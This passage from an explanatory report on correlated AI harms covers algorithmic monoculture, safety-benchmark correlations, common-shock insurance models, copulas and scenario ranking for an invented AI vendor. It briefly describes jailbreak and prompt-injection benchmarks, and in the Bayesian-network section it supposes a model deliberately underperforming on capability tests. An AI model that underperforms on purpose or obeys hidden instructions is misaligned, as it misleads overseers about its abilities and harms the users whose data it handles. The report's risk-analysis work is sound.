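Its results were less bleak when firms could go further down their lists to fill a fixed number of jobs. If all the firms then used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they ranked higher, because the most popular applicants received several offers and could choose. But extra applications helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

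Employers can also be worse off when they share an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, considered two firms that each hire one person, using either their own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next candidate on the same list, whereas its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently. Under fairly general conditions, and without any malfunction or unusual event, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm is better off choosing the algorithm, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

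Whether 20 rejections of one person are worse than one rejection each for 20 people is a question of values. The simulation shows why we can't answer it by counting rejections at each firm separately.

### Correlation between hazard categories

Studies also disagree about whether a model that is weak on one hazard tends to be weak on others.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few underlying traits that could explain the differences in scores. Among the 134 models with complete results, three traits explained 77% of the variance: strictness in refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, and a trait the researchers call contextual harm. Scores on two of the refusal benchmarks had a correlation of 0.89. Both had negative correlations, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a benchmark that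 rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,150 prompts meant to get past their safeguards, in ten languages and 18 harm categories. Models that refused one category of harm generally refused the others, and a single underlying trait explained most of the results. This trait explained about seven times as much of the variation as the next strongest, but only 3.3 times as much on a second dataset, just above the study's cut-off of 3. The study covered 61 configurations, but these came from 16 base models run with different settings, so their results are not independent.

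*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement among benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for a user. Across 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but labelled nearly every harmless record in R-Judge as unsafe.

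The studies differ most obviously in what they ask models to do. All 18 of Zhang and colleagues' categories test whether a model refuses a harmful request, so a general tendency to refuse could affect every category. Spotting danger in a record and resisting hidden instructions, however, are different skills. Wang and colleagues' own results support this explanation. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on another test of whether models comply with harmful requests.

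Scoring methods may also affect how closely the results of different tests agree. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look safe. A weak model could therefore look safe on AgentHarm but do badly on a test that requires good judgement.

Small samples are another likely reason. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, one measure of R-Judge performance seemed to trade off against performance on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 once they had tested 18. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 gave a correlation stronger than 0.5, either positive or negative. Even the result for 18 models is unstable, because leaving out one developer's models gives a correlation between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

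Hazards plausibly tend to occur together when the same safeguard has to prevent them. For the invented vendor, a good score for refusing harmful requests is weak evidence about wrong advice, data leaks or faulty deletions, since none of them requires a user to ask for something harmful.

### From shared errors to shared harm

Even a strong correlation between test scores doesn't mean that two harms will happen to the same customer, because the studies of hazard categories compare models with each other. Suppose one model has a 1% chance per customer per year of a leak and the same chance of a faulty deletion, and another has a 5% chance of each. The model that leaks more also deletes more, so the scores are perfectly correlated. But within each model, leaks and deletions could be independent, so that a customer with a leak would be no more likely than any other to suffer a deletion. The invented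 vendor runs only one model, so its losses depend on what happens within that model.

Shared wrong answers are an equally incomplete guide to harm across deployments. Even though the vendor's deployments share nearly all their weaknesses, its average of ten leaks a year could come from unrelated requests at about ten customers each year. It could also come from a trigger that reaches every customer at once, one year in a hundred, causing 1,000 leaks that year and none in the others. The model's test results could be the same in both cases.

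A shared error can cause many harms together only if several deployments meet the same trigger at about the same time and the error gets past their separate safeguards. When the output is advice, people also have to act on it. Spiro tested this last step using 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but a general movement towards the truth was enough to explain the change. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, so less experienced people might copy a model's mistakes more often.

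Models with different errors can still fail together if they rely on the same software. For example, the malicious version of LiteLLM could have stolen credentials from two companies whose models had no weaknesses in common. An analyst who measured only the correlation between models would have rated that risk as low.

### Data on harms that occur together

The most direct evidence of which harms occur together would be incident logs that record every kind of harm involved in each incident, along with the time, the customer, the software versions and the cause. Unlike public incident reports, these logs would also have to include customers who had no incidents, so that analysts could estimate how often two harms would coincide by chance.

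If the invented vendor's ten leaks and ten faulty deletions a year are independent, the expected number of customers affected by both is 0.1 a year. One such customer would not be very surprising, because it would happen by chance in about one year in ten. Two or more would happen by chance in only about one year in 250, so the vendor should then look for a shared cause.

The timing of incidents can reveal correlation across deployments. If ten leaks fall on random days of the year, the chance that any three share a day is less than one in 1,000. Three leaks on one day would therefore be good evidence of a common cause, unless customers do much of their work on certain days, such as at the end of the month.

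Logs are much less useful for rare events that affect every customer. If a faulty update has a 1% chance per year of hitting all 1,000 customers, there is a 95% chance that five years of logs contain no example. Having many customers doesn't solve this, because they all receive the same few updates. Near misses could help, such as a faulty update that the vendor stopped after it reached ten customers.

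Inventories of shared components can show possible common causes before anything goes wrong. Attackers first compromised LiteLLM in March 2026, but the security firm Hudson Rock did not link a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains until August, Help Net Security reports. An organisation with a list of its components and their versions could check its own exposure much sooner. The list needs to cover all installed software, because the October malware ran whenever Python started, even if an application never used LiteLLM. A vendor's inventory should also record which customers receive updates at the same time and which have their own permission settings. These inventories show how many customers one failure could reach, but not how likely a failure is.

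The third kind of evidence comes from giving many deployments the same trigger. The vendor could copy 100 customers' set-ups into a test environment and give each the same 200 triggers, such as a document with hidden instructions or a faulty permission update. For AI agents, Tieman and Markou recommend comparing complete configurations, including instructions, memory and tools as well as the model.

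Suppose 1% of these 20,000 trials end in failure. If the failures are independent, two particular customers will both fail on the same trigger about 0.01% of the time. If instead two of the triggers make every customer fail and the rest are harmless, both will fail 1% of the time, which is a hundred times as often, even though the average failure rate is the same. The vendor could also record leaks and deletions in the same trials to see whether one trigger causes both. It should run some of the tests simultaneously, because a backlog like the one in San Francisco appears only when many deployments need help at once. The vendor would still need to estimate how often each trigger occurs in real use.

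Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards often give many models the same questions, so leaderboard operators could track shared errors using results they already have. Measuring whether different systems harm the same people is harder. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one employer can't identify applicants whom every employer rejected. To find them, employers would have to combine records about individual applicants, which would create a privacy risk.

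## Calculating total harm when scenarios are dependent

Correlation does not change the average total harm, but it affects how far a single year's total can be from that average. Even a very small correlation can have a large effect when there are many deployments.

### One scenario across many deployments

Suppose each of *N* deployments has the same chance *p* of an event that costs *c*, and every pair of deployments has the same correlation *ρ*. Then:

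Variance of total harm = N × p(1 − p) × c² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The SD is the square root of the variance. In the invented case, scenario B (data leaks) has *N* = 1,000, *p* = 1% and *c* = $80,000. The average harm is $0.8m a year at every correlation, but the SD varies greatly:

| Correlation between customers (ρ) | Chance of a leak at a second customer, if the first has one | Average number of leaks among the other 999, if one customer has a leak | SD of total yearly harm |
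|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | $0.25m |
| 0.01 | 2% | 20 | $0.83m |
| 0.1 | 11% | 109 | $2.5m |
| 1 | 100% | 999 | $8.0m |

A correlation of 0.01 has little effect for two customers. It raises the chance that both have a leak in the same year from 0.01% to 0.02%. But 1,000 customers form 499,500 pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance. Even at a correlation of 0.001, the pairs together contribute about as much variance as all the customers do individually.

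If leaks are correlated, adding customers also eventually stops making a vendor's total harm much more predictable. With independent leaks, the SD falls from 31% of the average harm with 1,000 customers to 3% with 100,000. With a correlation of 0.01, it falls only from 104% to almost 100%.

Companies that sell AI subscriptions rely on the same averaging. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) treats a fixed-price subscription as insurance, in which light users pay for heavy ones. In a simulation with made-up inputs, 10,000 independent subscribers pay $500,000 a week and cost the provider $300,000 on average. The worst 1% of weeks cost about $311,000, so the provider looks very safe.

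Gomes warns that this no longer holds if something affects all the subscribers at once, such as a worse version of the model that uses more tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on every task. Suppose this doubled everyone's usage in one week out of 50. In each of the worst 1% of weeks, the provider would then spend about $600,000, for a loss of about $100,000.

The invented vendor could look for this kind of correlation in its yearly totals. If leaks were independent, it would see about ten a year, usually between 4 and 16. Totals such as 2, 25, 8, 0 and 21 would suggest that something makes leaks more likely everywhere in some years. Like other logs, these totals would probably not include a fault that occurs once in a century.

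### Several scenarios at once

For several scenarios, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for each pair:

Variance of total = sum of σᵢ² + 2 × sum over pairs of (ρᵢⱼ × σᵢ × σⱼ)

Here σᵢ is the SD of scenario *i*'s total harm, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the totals for scenarios *i* and *j*. The product ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ is the *covariance* of the two totals.

If everything in the invented case is independent, the SDs are $0.14m for wrong advice (A), $0.25m for leaks (B) and $0.19m for faulty deletions (C). The SD of the total is $0.34m, which is less than their sum because a bad year for one scenario is often an ordinary year for the others.

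Suppose that leaks and deletions have a correlation of 0.5 at the same customer, perhaps because some customers set their permissions carelessly, but that different customers remain independent. The SD of the total rises only to $0.41m, because the three scenarios form just three pairs and only one pair is correlated.

Correlation across customers increases the SD of the total much more than correlation between leaks and deletions at the same customer. If leaks at different customers have a correlation of 0.1, and so do deletions, the SD is about $3.2m even when leaks and deletions are uncorrelated with each other. The SD rises to $4.4m if leaks and deletions also have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, both at the same customer and across customers. A vendor with limited time should therefore find out whether one fault can affect many customers before refining its estimate of how often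 one customer suffers both harms.

### Limits when the dependence is unknown

Even with no information about dependence, the scenarios' separate probabilities limit how likely some combinations can be. Suppose an analyst has ten scenarios, each with a 5% chance of happening in a year.

| Outcome | Lowest possible chance | Chance if independent | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one scenario happens | 5% | 40% | 50% |
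| All ten happen | 0% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The chance that at least one of the ten scenarios happens is lowest when they always happen together and highest when no two ever happen together. In general, this chance is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of the probabilities.

Assuming independence is fairly cautious for the first outcome, since 40% is close to the maximum. For the second, the resulting estimate could be wrong by a factor of hundreds of billions. Analysts can therefore use independence as a rough guide to how often something will go wrong, but not to the chance of many things going wrong together.

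CVaR, the average harm in the worst share of years, has a similar limit. The CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. For the invented vendor, the worst 1% of years would cost about $3.4m on average if every event were independent. The upper limit is $160m, which would require every customer to suffer all three harms in the same year. That range is too wide for sensible planning, but the limit shows how much the $3.4m depends on independence.

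Even partial knowledge of how the scenarios are related can narrow the range. Suppose the analyst learns that five of the ten scenarios depend on one system and five on another, unrelated system. The chance of at least one harm is then between 10% and 44%, not much narrower than before. But the highest possible chance of all ten falls from 5% to 0.25%, because both systems would have to fail and their failures are independent. Showing that two groups of harms are unrelated can therefore greatly lower the upper bound on the chance of the largest disasters, without measuring any correlation within either group.

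### Modelling a common cause

When an analyst knows what could make harms happen together, the most direct approach is to include that cause in the calculation. Nuclear engineers do this for backup equipment. Two pumps that each fail 1% of the time would both fail 0.01% of the time if they were independent, but the same flood or maintenance mistake could disable both. In the *beta-factor model*, a share β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both pumps. If β is 10%, the chance that both fail is 0.1% from shared causes plus 0.9% × 0.9% from separate ones. The total is about 0.11%, 11 times the estimate under independence.

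The invented vendor could apply the same model to leaks:

1. Estimate the chance of the common cause, such as a 0.1% chance per year of a faulty update that causes a leak at every customer.
2. Subtract those leaks from the ordinary rate, which falls from 1% to 0.9%, so that they aren't counted twice.
3. Calculate the harm in years with and without the faulty update, and weight each by its probability.

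In an ordinary year, the vendor would expect nine leaks, costing $0.72m. In the rare year with a faulty update, it would have 1,000 leaks, costing $80m.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this kind of model to study whether insurers can cover losses caused by AI agents. They call the shared event a *common shock*, and give it a probability *q*. If μ₀ is a customer's average loss in a period without the shock and μ₁ is the average loss in a period with it, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches:

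q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The derivation splits the variance into two parts. One comes from differences in luck between customers, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of customers grows. The other comes from whether the shock happens at all, and it stays the same because all customers experience the same shock.

For the vendor's leaks, *q* is 0.1%, μ₀ is about $720 and μ₁ is $80,000. The formula gives an SD of about $2,510 per customer. The full calculation for 1,000 customers gives $2,520, so increasing the number of customers to 100,000 would make almost no difference to the SD per customer. The SD of the total harm to 1,000 customers is about $2.5m, the same as for a correlation of 0.1 in the first table. For rare events that hit everyone, the share of harm from the common cause roughly equals the correlation between customers.

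Xu and colleagues also show that if an insurer has a very large number of customers and its assets per customer are below the average loss in a shock, its chance of being unable to pay is at least *q*. An insurer covering the vendor's leaks with $40,000 per customer, 50 times the expected harm, would still fail whenever the faulty update happened.

Pricing each customer accurately doesn't solve this problem. In the simulated portfolio, accounting for the customer, the task and the agent's actions cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but a shared shock would still hit all the customers together. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend handling losses from shared model updates through payout limits, exclusions, insurance for the insurer, or government support. The mathematics is sound if the assumptions hold, but insurers don't yet have records of AI-agent claims from which to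 estimate *q* or μ₁. The study's dollar figures come from scenarios based partly on public incidents.

The result also depends on what share of customers the shock harms. If the faulty update caused a leak at only 30% of customers, and the overall leak rate stayed at 1%, the SD of the vendor's total would be about $0.8m instead of $2.5m. The vendor could estimate that share by testing the same fault on copies of many customers' set-ups, even if it doesn't know how often such a fault will occur.

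### Shared causes in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can include several common causes. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause, called a *parent*, to the events it affects, then estimates each event's probability for every combination of its parents.

For example, suppose an attack has two steps and half of all attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and an unskilled attacker 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds 50% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed. Treating skill as a parent of both steps gives 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 1%, or 41%.

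Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks for their cyber risk models and suggest representing a cause such as an attacker's skill as a shared parent of the steps it affects. Their conditional estimates for each step can also capture the link between steps. In this example, perfect estimates would be 50% for the first step and 82% for the second, which also gives 41%. To reach 82%, an expert would have to realise that most attackers who pass the first step are skilled. An expert who pictured an average attacker at both steps would give 50% twice, and the model would underestimate the risk.

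Ignoring a shared step can also make the risk look too high. Suppose an attacker has two methods of stealing data, and both require getting into the network first. The chance of getting in is 20%, and each method then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each method has a 10% chance overall, so treating the two as independent gives a 19% chance that at least one works. But both fail if the attacker never gets in. Once the attacker is in, the chance that at least one works is 75%, so the correct answer is 20% × 75%, or 15%. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the shared step once.

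Estimates for different scenarios can also be wrong for the same reason. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that fail to reveal what an AI model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. Every scenario that relies on those tests would then look safer than it is. They expect that if a risk model included this possibility, its probability would matter more than any other input.

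An invented example shows why dependence could matter so much. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tests are right and each of ten scenarios has a 4% chance of happening in a given year, and a 10% chance that the tests missed something and each scenario has a 14% chance. The average is still 5% per scenario. Compared with ten independent 5% risks, the chance of at least one harm barely changes, from 40% to 38%, but the chance of four or more harms in the same year is about four times as high.

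Disagreement between experts creates a similar problem. Suppose one expert thinks each step of a two-step attack has a 20% chance of success and another thinks each has a 2% chance. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 11% × 11%, or 1.2%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first and then averaging the results gives 2.0%. Murray and colleagues' simulation takes the second approach by drawing all the inputs for a run from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together.

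The main drawback of a Bayesian network is that someone has to choose the arrows, which Touzet and colleagues point out is a strong assumption and hard to check fully. If the vendor doesn't think to include a shared login service, the network will treat the harms as unrelated, however carefully the vendor estimates everything else.

### Correlation matrices

A *correlation matrix* is a table with the correlation between every pair of scenarios. It doesn't require the analyst to know why harms occur together. To use one, the analyst:

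1. estimates each scenario's SD
2. estimates the correlation for each pair
3. puts both into the variance formula.

The number of pairs grows quickly. Ten scenarios need 45 correlations, and the 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey would need 276.

The correlations also have to be consistent with one another. If two scenarios each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. An analyst who estimates each pair separately can easily break this rule and could then get an impossible negative variance.

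For yes-or-no events, the probabilities also limit how high the correlation can be. Each invented customer has a 5% chance of receiving wrong advice and a 1% chance of a leak. Even if every customer with a leak also received wrong advice, most cases of wrong advice would happen without a leak, so the correlation can't exceed 0.44. Choosing 0.44 because it looks moderate would therefore mean assuming the strongest possible link.

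A correlation matrix is enough to calculate an SD, but not to calculate the chance of a disaster. Here are two invented patterns of leaks, both with an average harm of about $0.8m a year, a correlation between customers of about 0.1 and an SD of about $2.5m:

- **Rare disaster.** In one year in 1,000, every customer has a leak. In the other years, about nine do.
- **Occasional bad year.** In one year in 11, about 109 customers have a leak. In the other years, none do.

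The chance that harm exceeds $5m in a year is 0.1% in the first pattern and 9% in the second. The chance that it exceeds $20m is still 0.1% in the first pattern but practically zero in the second. A vendor with $12m in reserve could survive every bad year in the second pattern, but the disaster in the first would ruin it. The correlation and the standard deviation alone are not enough to distinguish the two patterns.

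### Copulas

A *copula* lets an analyst choose how harms occur together separately from how likely or costly each one is. Formally, it is a function *C* that combines the separate distributions *F* into a joint one:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

In practice, analysts usually simulate it. With a *Gaussian copula*, the steps are:

1. Choose a distribution for each harm, such as a 99% chance of $0 and a 1% chance of $80,000.
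2. Choose a correlation matrix, and draw one random number per harm from normal distributions with those correlations.
3. Convert each number to a percentile. A number at the 99.5th percentile, for example, represents an outcome worse than 99.5% of outcomes.
4. Look up the harm at that percentile. With the distribution above, anything over the 99th percentile is a leak.
5. Add the harms, and repeat many thousands of times.

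A *t copula* works the same way, except that in the second step one extra random number scales all the others. In some runs, this makes them all more extreme at once. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes these joint extremes more common.

The choice of copula matters most for rare events. This table shows how often harms would occur together if the underlying random numbers have a correlation of 0.5, using a t copula with four degrees of freedom:

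| Harms | All occur, if independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two harms, 5% chance each | 0.25% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Two harms, 1% chance each | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.29% |
| Two harms, 0.1% chance each | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.026% |
| Five harms, 1% chance each | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 13,400 | 1 in 1,700 |

The two copulas give fairly similar answers for events with a 5% probability. For events with a 0.1% probability, the t copula makes a joint event about five times as likely as the Gaussian copula does, and almost eight times as likely for five harms at once. As the events get rarer, the chance that one harm accompanies the other falls towards zero with the Gaussian copula but never falls below about 25% with this t copula.

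The 0.5 in these examples is the correlation between the underlying random numbers, not between the harms. For two harms with a 1% chance each, the correlation between the harms is only about 0.12 with the Gaussian copula and 0.28 with the t copula. An analyst who measured a correlation of 0.5 between harms in incident logs and used it as the correlation parameter of a Gaussian copula would therefore underestimate how often the harms coincide.

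For a leak and a deletion at the same customer, several years of logs could show which copula is right, provided customers are otherwise independent. With 1,000 customers, there would be about 1.3 joint events a year under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 under the t copula. For shocks that affect all customers together, the vendor gets only one observation a year and might need centuries of data.

Gomes also concludes that, for AI disasters in general, there are too few past losses to estimate how strongly extreme harms are correlated. Gomes suggests using estimates from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases instead. This is probably better than having no estimate, but a data leak can't be reversed the way a cloud outage can.

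Touzet and colleagues consider copulas useful for modelling correlated failures across AI agents, but note that choosing the right one can be difficult. Murray and colleagues would use a copula only when they can't identify a cause. This is sensible because a vendor can look for evidence of a cause such as a faulty update, but has no obvious way to find evidence for a copula parameter such as four degrees of freedom.

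### A simulated AI workflow

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies a copula to a hypothetical delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier compares versions of the business that use no AI, AI only for picking, and AI for all three stages. In the example, AI usually does the work faster or more accurately, but each AI stage has a small chance of an unusual failure.

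Since there is little data on such failures, Perrier suggests using "lookalike" distributions. For example, an analyst could start with records from older warehouse robots, add a small chance of an extreme failure, and update the distribution as data on the AI system comes in.

Perrier links the stages with a Gaussian copula, and separately with a *Markov chain*. In a Markov chain, a system moves between states such as "working", "minor failure" and "major failure", and the chance of each move depends on the current state. A failure in forecasting can therefore make a failure in picking more likely. These are the results, all from made-up inputs:

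| Version | Copula: average | Copula: worst 5% | Markov chain: average | Markov chain: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 129.8 |
| AI for picking only | 10.9 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 165.6 |
| AI for all stages | 11.8 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 210.8 |

The numbers represent cost or delay, and the two methods use different scales. In both methods, using AI for everything has the worst tail. But using AI only for picking improves the worst 5% of outcomes in the copula model and worsens them in the Markov chain, so a business could reach opposite decisions depending on which method it used.

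Perrier presents the Markov results as an example of how correlated AI failures can amplify risk. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the versions also differ in how often each stage fails and how badly. Isolating it would require changing only the links between stages.

The copula model also appears to add forecasting errors to picking and delivery times without taking their absolute values. If so, an underestimate of demand would be subtracted from the total, offsetting delays elsewhere. The average of 13.0 without AI fits this, since picking averages 10, delivery averages about 3 and forecasting errors average zero. The study is therefore useful as a demonstration of the steps, but its numbers are weak evidence about real AI systems.

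### When assuming independence is reasonable

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber risk models treat factors as independent even though some are probably linked, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success.

SaferAI's researchers say they made this choice because a copula would need extra inputs, which experts would have to estimate. The researchers aren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm if those estimates were poor.

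However, assuming independence is also an estimate, because it sets every correlation to zero. In scenario B, if the true correlation between customers is 0.01, assuming zero makes the SD 3.3 times too small, while guessing 0.1 makes it 3.0 times too large. In this case, a guess that is ten times too high is slightly more accurate than assuming independence. But if the true correlation is 0.001, assuming zero makes the SD only 1.4 times too small, while guessing 0.1 makes it 7 times too large. So SaferAI's concern is justified when correlations are tiny or experts tend to exaggerate them, but not in general.

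SaferAI's estimates are mainly averages of products, which depend on correlation, unlike averages of sums. Suppose there could be either 100 or 1,000 attacks a year, and the chance of success could be either 1% or 10%, with each value equally likely. If the two are independent, the average is about 30 successful attacks a year. If more attacks always go with a higher chance of success, the average is about 50, and if they always go with a lower chance, it is 10.

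Assuming independence could therefore make this estimate too low by a factor of 1.7 or too high by a factor of three. That error is serious, but it is smaller than the gap SaferAI sometimes found between human and AI estimates of the increase in damage, which was more than tenfold. It is defensible to spend a limited budget on improving the separate estimates first.

The same argument doesn't work for estimating the chance of a disaster across many scenarios or deployments. In the example with ten scenarios, assuming independence gave a 1-in-10-trillion chance that all ten would happen, when the true chance could be as high as 5%. Any plausible guess about a common cause would be less misleading. If SaferAI combined its nine cyber scenarios into one estimate of the worst possible year, it would need to account for how a single, more capable AI model could make several of the attacks easier.

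### Asking experts about dependence

Where there is little data, experts will have to supply estimates of dependence. Asking them for a correlation directly is unlikely to work well, since few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. Asking for a conditional probability is clearer: "If customer 1 has a leak this year, what is the chance that customer 2 does too?" The analyst can convert the answer to a correlation:

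ρ = (conditional chance − ordinary chance) / (1 − ordinary chance)

For rare events, this question still requires too much precision. In scenario B, answering 2% instead of 1% more than triples the SD. Experts would probably find it easier to estimate how many of the other 999 customers would have a leak in the same year if one customer had a leak. Answers of 10, 20 and 109 correspond to correlations of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and an engineer who knows how updates reach customers could give reasons for choosing one of them.

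Very different patterns can produce the same correlation, so the analyst should also ask about extremes. For example, the analyst could ask how many customers would have a leak in the worst year out of 100, and what would have to go wrong for half of them to have one. The answer to the second question may reveal a common cause that the analyst can then model directly.

Analysts can also use conditional questions to check whether an expert's answers are consistent. Suppose a customer has a 1% chance of a leak and a 5% chance of wrong advice, and an expert says that a customer with a leak has a 30% chance of also receiving wrong advice. A customer with wrong advice must then have a 6% chance of a leak. If the expert says 20% instead, the analyst should ask which of the two answers the expert trusts more.

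The number of estimates experts must make depends on how the dependence is modeled. The ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware study would need 45 correlations, or 225 if the correlations could differ at each of the five levels of AI capability. With one shared cause that is either present or absent, the experts would instead estimate each factor twice, once with the cause present and once with it absent, as well as the probability that the cause is present. At a single level of capability, this takes 21 estimates, compared with 55 for the ten factors and all their correlations.

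## When correlation changes the ranking of scenarios

Correlation cannot change a ranking by expected harm if the estimate for each scenario stays the same. It can change the ranking if the vendor gives extra weight to very bad years, or if harm grows faster than the number of victims.

### Expected harm does not depend on correlation

Let *X* be a year's harm from leaks and *Y* its harm from deletions. The expected total is the sum over every combination of outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

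E[X + Y] = Σ (x + y) × P(x, y) = Σ x × P(x, y) + Σ y × P(x, y) = E[X] + E[Y]

The last step works because summing P(x, y) over every possible *y* gives P(x), no matter how the two harms are related. Correlation affects how often particular values of *X* and *Y* occur together, but not how often each value occurs overall. The same proof works for any number of scenarios or customers.

In the invented example, data leaks (B) average ten a year whether they are unrelated or hit all 1,000 customers together in one year out of 100. Their expected harm is $0.8m either way, so they stay second, behind wrong advice (A) at $1.0m and ahead of faulty deletions (C) at $0.6m.

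Welfare economists use the same identity. *Assessing risky social situations* points out that adding up people's expected utilities gives the same answer as taking the expected value of their sum. Someone who judges outcomes only by that sum therefore has no reason to care about correlation in itself.

Learning about a correlation can still change the estimates. Suppose the vendor's 1% leak rate comes from logs of years in which no faulty update hit everyone. If such an update has even a 0.25% chance per year, it adds about $0.2m to B's expected harm, making it about equal to A's. Any change in the ranking would then happen because the old estimate left out some leaks, not because the leaks are correlated.

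### When harm grows faster than the number of victims

The calculation for B also assumes that each leak costs $80,000 however many others there are, which is wrong if victims compete for help. Suppose the vendor's response team can contain 50 leaks a year, and every leak beyond that costs $160,000. If leaks are independent, there are almost never more than 50, so B's expected harm stays at $0.8m a year. If all 1,000 leaks come in one year out of 100, that year costs $156m, and the average rises to $1.56m a year. B then ranks above A on expected harm alone. Raising the cost of each uncontained leak by just over 26%, rather than doubling it, would be enough to change the ranking.

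Waymo's remote team hit this kind of limit in the San Francisco blackout.

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe a more catastrophic risk as a *mean-preserving spread*, a change that keeps the average number of victims the same but makes extreme outcomes more likely. If each additional victim adds more harm than the last, a spread raises the average harm.

Costs can also grow more slowly than the number of victims. Suppose $30,000 of each leak's cost goes to finding the fault, and one investigation is enough if every leak has the same cause. A year with 1,000 leaks would then cost about $50m instead of $80m. If all leaks came in such years, B's expected harm would be about $0.5m, and B would fall from second to last. The vendor should therefore check which costs it would pay for every leak and which it would pay only once before assuming that shared failures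 are worse.

### Adding a penalty for bad years

A vendor that dislikes unpredictable losses could rank scenarios by this score:

Score = expected harm + λ × SD

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of expected harm that the vendor considers as bad as one extra dollar of SD. When λ is zero, the score is just expected harm. B overtakes A when λ exceeds:

(expected harm of A − expected harm of B) / (SD of B − SD of A)

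The numerator is always $0.2m. A's SD is about $0.14m if wrong advice is independent across customers. B's SD depends on the correlation between customers, as calculated earlier. The last column assumes that deletions are as strongly correlated as leaks.

| Correlation between customers (ρ) | SD of B | λ at which B overtakes A | λ at which C overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.25m | 1.76 | 7.9 |
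| 0.01 | $0.83m | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | $2.5m | 0.084 | 0.23 |
| 1 | $8.0m | 0.026 | 0.069 |

If leaks are independent, the vendor must care a great deal about variability to rank them first. If their correlation is 0.1, it only has to consider a dollar of standard deviation as bad as about eight cents of expected harm.

With λ fixed at 0.5, a correlation of about 0.0036 is enough to change which harm to fix first. At that level, a leak at one customer raises the chance of a leak at another from 1% to only 1.36%, a difference the vendor could easily miss.

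These thresholds also assume that errors in advice (A) are independent of each other, which may be false if the model has learned a wrong fact. If advice and leaks (B) both have a correlation of 0.1, B overtakes A at a λ of 0.17 instead of 0.084. If leaks are independent and advice has a correlation above about 0.0023, B never overtakes A, because A has both the higher average and the higher SD. The vendor therefore needs evidence about correlation for mundane harms as well as alarming ones.

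CVaR ranks B first whether leaks are independent or all happen together. In the worst 1% of years, B costs about $1.5m if leaks are independent and $80m if they all happen together, compared with about $1.4m for A. With many independent events, yearly totals roughly follow a bell curve, and the worst 1% average about 2.7 SDs above the mean. Using CVaR is then like setting λ to 2.7, which is above the 1.76 needed to rank B first. If all leaks happen together, the worst 1% are about ten SDs above the mean, so CVaR penalises B even more heavily.

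The SD score can also give absurd results for likely harms. If λ is above 1, a 50% chance of a $10m loss scores worse than a guaranteed $10m loss, because its score is $5m + λ × $5m. The problem matters much less for rare harms, since a 1% chance of the same loss scores worse than the guaranteed loss only if λ is above about 10.

### How much each scenario adds to the total risk

Scoring each scenario by its own SD leaves out its correlation with the others. *Marginal contribution* includes it. If *T* is the total harm from scenarios *X₁* to *Xₙ*, the variance of *T* is its covariance with itself, which splits into one part per scenario:

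Variance of T = Cov(X₁, T) + Cov(X₂, T) + … + Cov(Xₙ, T)

Dividing by the SD of *T* gives parts that add up to the total SD:

Contribution of scenario i = Cov(Xᵢ, T) / SD of T

Cutting every loss in a scenario by 1% lowers the total SD by about 1% of that scenario's contribution to it.

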